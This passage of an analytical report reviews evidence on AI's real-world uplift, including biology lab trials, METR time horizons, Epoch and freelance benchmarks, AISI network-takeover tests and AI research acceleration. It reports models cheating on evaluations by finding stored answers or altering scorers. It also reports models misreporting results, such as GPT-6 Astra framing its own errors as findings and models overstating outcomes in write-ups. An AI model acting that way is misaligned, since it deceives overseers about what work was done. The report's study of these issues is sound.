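| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

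Output can rise by at most 26% while the finishing work stays the same, however much code AI writes. If AI could do the finishing work equally well, output would jump. AI could therefore be one step away from a very large effect even if releases have risen only slightly.

The pattern fits the bottleneck idea, and so does the review delay at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. But the stages in the first table are not equal units of work. AI may write longer code for the same feature, so 17 times as many lines may be much less than 17 times as much progress. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to release, and some projects begun with AI may be unfinished.

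Demand could be the limit instead. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them; the data aren't enough to tell which. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

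These explanations have different consequences for developers' jobs. If human review is the bottleneck, AI that reviews well would greatly increase the supply of software and remove the reviewer's role. If users already have most of the apps they want, better AI would mainly let companies produce the same software with fewer people. The release figures are good evidence that gains on single tasks overstate gains in final output, but they fit both explanations, so they are weaker evidence of what limits output.

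### Trials in biology laboratories

Biology researchers have compared how much AI helps with written tasks and with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI assistance in the laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks, three of which modelled the core of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models, while the others could use the internet with AI blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

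Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On the core task that most participants could manage, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it cannot rule out a doubling.

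Forecasters had expected more than the trial found. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected 27% of participants to finish with AI and 12% without it.

AI helped novices much more when the whole test was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper says 4.16 times, but that is a ratio of odds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The same seems to be true of professional scientists.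 Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Written tests and practical ability

Before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR note (2026). In the trial, however, participants who could use o3 were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without AI.

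One explanation is that experts write the test questions. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then carry out the correct steps by hand. In the trial, 40% of the participants who had AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task, which began with planning that could be done entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and since only 12 succeeded, laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan going into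 the final attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

People who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is an upper estimate of how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan. Still, more of the 60 people failed with an unworkable plan (31) than with a workable one (17). The AI often gave incorrect advice, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's small effect is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help.

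Written tests can overstate how much AI helps novices, and they can miss further improvements once a model has reached the top score. Suppose AI answers 90% of well-posed questions correctly, a novice gets a usable question across half the time, and the novice then carries out a correct answer successfully 40% of the time. The novice succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of the time, far below the test score. If a new model copes better with muddled questions, so that 90% of the novice's questions get across, success rises to 32% while the test score stays at 90%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written requests much less reliably than newer models do.

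### Why uplift is becoming harder to measure

AI companies replace their models in less time than a careful trial takes. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, independently of companies' release schedules, and starting to develop trial designs that can measure how much AI helps experts.

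A trial of a few weeks can test the latest model, but only on people who are still learning to use it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain from AI kept growing over at least the first nine months of use. A trial that long would give users time to practise, but the model may be out of date by the end.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, who in biosecurity may be the whole concern. If AI turned two novices in every hundred from certain failures into certain successes and did nothing for the rest, the average uplift would be two percentage points. In a trial with 75 people in each group, that would mean one or two extra successes on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

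The comparison group of people working without AI is also disappearing, as METR found with its developers. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back. Surveys are cheaper, but METR (2026) warns in an account of its own survey on AI use that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. Any group that still works without AI will also become less typical, and its members may be out of practice.

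Human contribution does not have this problem, because it is measured against AI working alone. The software company could measure one part of it, the value of human review, by randomly choosing which pull requests a person reviews and counting the faults later found in each group. The company already lets almost a third of pull requests through without human review, so the experiment would require little more than tracking the results.

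## What tests of unaided AI work have found

To measure how much people contribute, researchers need to know how often AI succeeds without help. Tests of AI alone are quicker than trials with people, and researchers can repeat each task many times. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50%.

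### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which starts with timing people on tasks. METR pays contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR often relies on an expert's estimate.

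The AI then attempts each task, usually in six separate runs, and each run passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people time *t*, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

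According to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can keep working. METR finds that AI is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. By this definition, an insurance clerk's year consists mostly of short tasks, while finding the cause of a fault in a complex system may be a single long one. An AI with a short horizon could therefore do a clerk's whole day of work if it were reliable enough.

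*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is the time human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

Estimating the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time requires some tasks that it usually passes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Its suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR notes that none took longer than 30 hours. When an AI passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how researchers assume its success rate falls on tasks longer than those tested.

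METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its test tasks.

A few tasks could change such an estimate by hours. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the model's high scores on five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, so the high scores may reflect a particular strength in that kind of work.

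Failures on very easy tasks also affected the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its results would have been better. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Passing all the short tasks would have almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

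The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the tasks that appear longest are probably too high on average, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR also ignores failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. If two people give up on a task after a long day and a third finishes it in three hours, METR records three hours.

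ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless the errors differ between short and long tasks. They could differ if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

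A steady trend in time horizons also need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. AI therefore needed much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

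### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

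A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate of 2025. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon is now about 17 times GPT-5's, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

METR also tested work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse on it. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people.

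How developers train AI helps explain this gap. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer within seconds. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm.

These results suggest that AI could take over a researcher's long technical tasks well before it can decide what research is worth doing. They are less informative about how long that second step will take. A count of useful designs stays at zero whether the designs are hopeless or just short of useful. If METR's staff scored designs out of ten and needed a seven, models could improve from two to six without changing the count, and the next release could then produce several useful designs. Tracking the scores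 would give more warning than counting successes.

### If failure is equally likely at every moment

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for working out how long a task AI can do more reliably. It assumes that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length *h*, much as a radioactive material decays:

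success rate = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

For a success rate *p*, the horizon is *h* × log(1/*p*) / log 2, where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of *h*, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. The table compares this model's results for GPT-5 with those from the type of curve METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon in Ord's model | GPT-5 in Ord's model | GPT-5 on METR's type of curve |
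|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |

GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, well below the 32% that Ord's model predicts. This is only weak evidence against Ord's model, because the ratio depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. For recent AI models, METR found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made its published 80% horizons too low.

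GPT-5's repeated runs are a better test of whether the risk of failure is constant. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk of failure per minute of task length had been the same for all of them, GPT-5 would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each run. Over six runs, it would then have had the same result every time on only 3% to 7% of tasks, instead of about two thirds.

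Whether GPT-5 failed therefore depended mostly on which task it attempted. Its risk of failure may still have been constant throughout each task, as long as some tasks were much riskier than others. In that case, a single horizon cannot describe its reliability on any particular task.

The difference matters to employers because they can hand over the tasks on which AI always succeeds, if they can identify those tasks in advance. An AI whose 99% horizon is half a minute could then do some two-hour tasks unsupervised.

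Repeated attempts also help less when most failures are on the same tasks. With three tries and an employer who can recognise a correct result, AI would succeed on 87.5% of tasks if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, but on only 62.5% if its results followed GPT-5's pattern of thirds.

Even if Ord's model is only roughly right, an AI with a long 50% horizon can be reliable only on much shorter tasks. Under the model, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. With a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, the 99% horizon would be about nine minutes.

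METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Small faults in the tests would also affect the results. If one task in 100 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, a perfect AI would score only 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the ones it measures. If they do, the horizons will have to double about six more times before AI can complete with 99% reliability the tasks it now completes half the time.

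### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to use tools and find the background information themselves. Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would expect an employee to meet, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely automate the task.

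Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

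GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the final write-up could easily have believed the finding, so a check at the end of a chain may miss this kind of error.

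An AI that scores 65% may be much less than 65% of the way to doing the work alone. If a task has 20 independent requirements, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of the chances of meeting each one, as in the O-ring model of production. An AI that meets each requirement 65% of the time would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts, and one that meets each 90% of the time would do so in 12% of attempts. Most of the progress towards unaided completion would therefore come within the last ten points of the score.

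If AI instead always meets the same 19 of 20 requirements and fails the last one, it scores 95% but never completes the task. The average score does not show that this one requirement is the bottleneck.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but it hides progress. If AI scores 65% on each of five tasks and 100% on a sixth, removing the sixth lowers the average from 71% to 65%. Keeping track of how many tasks have been removed also helps readers interpret the results.

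In November 2026 Epoch published results for six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Those two models have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability, which combines results from many tests, so a top score on such an index does not guarantee acceptable work in a particular office.

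These results are good evidence that AI could not yet replace Epoch's staff, but they come from a single employer and from work that involves a lot of research and design. The standard is also strict, since managers send back people's first drafts too. If an AI needed two rounds of comments and a new employee needed three, both would fail at the first attempt, but the AI would need less of the manager's time.

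### Freelance projects and professional documents

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers a wider range of work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and measures how often AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In its early results, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, according to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the essay by Hong, Burnham and Bye.

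Those figures are for 2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones. The reasons for failure are more informative. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or the files were malformed. Better tools could quickly fix malformed files, perhaps across many kinds of project at once, but raising the quality of the work will probably require better models.

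Results were very different on OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025. In this test, experts compare AI-produced documents, such as reports and spreadsheets, with a professional's version, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

Much of the gap between the two tests comes from the work they include. Each GDPval task requires a single piece of work and comes with the files needed to produce it. The freelance projects include video, animation and three-dimensional design, and a client needs every part of the project. Neither test covers the work done before an assignment arrives or after a customer complains, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole role.

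In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas and that many tasks are not worth the price of the best model. Their own test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rate it poor at software engineering.

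Choosing the most valuable fields makes sense for comparing the best models, but it is less useful for predicting which workers AI will replace. Most people work in fields that this test omits, and a cheaper model may be good enough for many of their tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's results also varied by field, so an average across fields is a poor predictor of performance in any one of them. To predict replacement in a single role, researchers would need to sample that role's tasks, as Epoch did.

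### What distorts the results

In most tests, AI gets clearer instructions than people get at work. The tasks in METR's main suite are self-contained and have precise goals, whereas a manager may ask an analyst to find out why sales fell and leave the analyst to decide which data to examine. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. If the hardest part of a role is working out what to do, a test with complete instructions leaves that part out.

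Missing context can distort results in either direction. METR's contractors know little about a project when they start, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. An experienced employee might finish a 40-hour task from the suite in ten hours. An AI that succeeds at it half the time would then be doing only ten hours of that employee's work, so the measured horizon would be too long. But the AI also starts without context, and it might do better with access to the company's records and past decisions.

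Automatic scoring favours work with clear answers and can miss faults in other work. A program may pass every test its users supplied and still be difficult to maintain or lack instructions. METR found that AI's success rate dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this bias has made AI look far more capable than it is. He compares 80% horizons based on benchmark scores with horizons based on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI staff's use and 41 times as long as those from Google staff's use.

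METR's findings make the direction of this difference plausible, but its size is much less certain. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates based on the models' scores on other tests, because METR had not measured the horizons directly. Real assignments can also fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing permissions. If 15% of assignments were impossible for such reasons, AI would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The measured 80% horizon could then be very short even if AI did well on the long assignments that were possible.

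AI developers may also train their models on the kinds of task that a test contains. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an older version of the suite, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the best models at the time. Most of these involved cybersecurity or machine learning, where developers were already working to improve their models. The post argues that the trend is therefore unlikely to hold for other work. However, METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels, so the length of the software tasks AI can do is a poor guide to the length of the tasks it can do in law or accounting.

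Models can also cheat, for example by finding a stored copy of the answer or altering the program that scores their work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for suspicious runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores.

When a test has few long tasks, how researchers count cheating can change the result considerably. Suppose an AI passes 7 of 14 tasks honestly, cheats on 3 and fails 4. Its success rate is 71% if the researchers count cheating as success, 64% if they leave those tasks out, and 50% if they count it as failure. Only the last figure measures how often the AI did the work. Cheating is worse for an employer than an ordinary failure, because the work appears finished and nobody knows to redo it.

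## Evidence from hacking and AI research

In 2026, AI systems began to take over well-protected test networks without human help. That year they also did a growing share of AI research, but people still set its direction and often had to step in. The same models do both kinds of work, almost entirely on computers, so something else must explain the difference.

### Three simulated networks

The best record of hacking by AI without human help comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems. It builds simulated networks and measures whether a model can take one over from start to finish. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts,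 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish this network. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

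AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. In December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

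| Network | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | | |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

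GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was less than a specialist charging $100 an hour would earn in two hours.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore measure what the models can do against good but unattended defences. A real company might notice an intruder during a run of 15 or 40 hours.

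### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. It paused some internal work on Astra and restricted the model's access to networks and tools (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first Critical rating it had given any model.

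OpenAI based the decision on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test that uses known security flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. In the expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks that used them.

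A model can meet the Critical threshold by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI's published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, so the rating must also rest on judgement or unpublished evidence. Zero Energy is closer to the threshold's alternative condition, a novel attack carried out from a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. This is useful support from outside the company, though the results come from a simulated target.

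In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking. Its first Critical rating came about seven months later, so anyone who took the High rating as an early warning of unaided hacking had about that long to prepare.

### A jump in ability or a pass mark?

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. Results went from no successes to success in every run, but a test that counts only complete takeovers would show a similar jump even if ability rose smoothly.

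The Last Ones shows how this can happen, because AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would imply per-step success rates of 95.3% for Opus 4.6 and 97.6% for Mythos Preview. Over 32 steps, this small difference would lead to a 22% chance of a complete takeover for Opus 4.6 and 46% for Mythos Preview. In the actual tests, Opus 4.6 achieved a complete takeover in none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of its ten. With so few attempts, both results may be below the estimates by chance, or a few steps may be much harder than the rest.

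Before any model had finished the network, Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through it, measured by the average number of steps.

The same arithmetic explains only part of the change on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in ten runs out of ten, for example, its true rate could still have been as high as 26%. In an attack with 30 equally hard steps, raising the success rate from 26% to 76% would require cutting the failure rate per step from about 4.4% to 0.9%. Even on these assumptions, which make the change look small, Astra would have had to make about a fifth as many mistakes as Sol.

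Tests with more than one level of difficulty also show a large gain, but not a leap from nothing to everything. The security company Irregular gave both models tasks involving real software and hardware. These are the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
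| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of this work, and Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard tasks. Sol did about equally well at the three lower difficulty levels, so a task's difficulty label was a poor predictor of how well AI would do on it.

The time limit on a test can also affect when a leap seems to occur. If AISI had stopped every run on Zero Energy after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded. The breakthrough would then have seemed to come mainly with the later model. On The Last Ones, models made more progress as AISI allowed them more computing power, up to the limit of the test. A model that fails may therefore need more time or computing power.

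Before these results, AISI had already raised its estimate of how fast AI was improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold.

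The most likely explanation is a large and unusually fast rise in ability, which the pass mark made look even more abrupt. Now that success on Zero Energy has reached 100%, only time and cost can still show progress on that network. Both fell by about 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much research AI completes at OpenAI

AI research has no single test comparable to the takeover of a network, so most of the evidence comes from inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

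That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, which can rise without much more research getting done. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), offers a more useful measure. It estimates that in October AI completed on its own 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that the average hides large differences between kinds of work. AI succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

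To see how these rates affect a researcher's day, suppose a task takes three hours by hand. The researcher first gives it to AI, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI failed.

| Work | Completed by AI alone | Researcher's time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, March | 23% | 159 minutes | 12% |
| All tasks, October | 46% | 117 minutes | 35% |
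| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 58 minutes | 68% |
| Code that runs models for users | 25% | 155 minutes | 14% |

Doubling the success rate almost triples the time saved, because the researcher has to check every attempt whether or not it succeeds. But the researcher is still needed for every kind of work in the table, even monitoring, where one attempt in five fails.

Combining tasks makes unaided completion much rarer. If a project needed one task from each of the last two rows, and failures were independent, AI would finish both about 20% of the time. A perfect success rate on monitoring would raise this only to 25%, whereas doubling the success rate on the code would raise it to 40%. OpenAI similarly says of its own work that a failure in any part of the research process can delay the whole process.

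The success rates may not represent research as a whole. In September, OpenAI had an AI system judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks were probably the more open-ended ones, on which AI tends to do worse. Researchers also choose which tasks to give AI, and if they choose harder ones as it improves, the success rate will understate its progress.

In the six months before the September report, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The share of successes that needed intervention is close to a direct measure of human contribution, and OpenAI can track it without running a trial.

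### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's main estimate is that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

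At twice the earlier pace, a year's progress takes six months, with a range of about four to nine months. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. The central estimate supports her view, but the range also includes speedups well below a doubling.

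METR's estimate is the best available from outside an AI company, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind it and have to trust METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

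METR's access still gave it considerably better evidence than had been available earlier. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey of how staff used its model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

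The pace of research could double while people still did between a quarter and half of the work. Under the earlier formula for output per worker, automating half of the work doubles what each researcher produces. If progress rises only with the square root of research labour, because computing power is also scarce, doubling the pace requires the equivalent of four times the labour, which means automating 75% of the work.

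METR's tests of individual models are consistent with this. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. On a more open-ended research task, though, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

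By September, METR (2026) had rated the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 well above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly and reports from Anthropic's staff. METR still considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Its doubts are therefore more about the models' judgement than their ability to write code or run experiments.

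### An attempt at original research

Epoch AI tested that weakness by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

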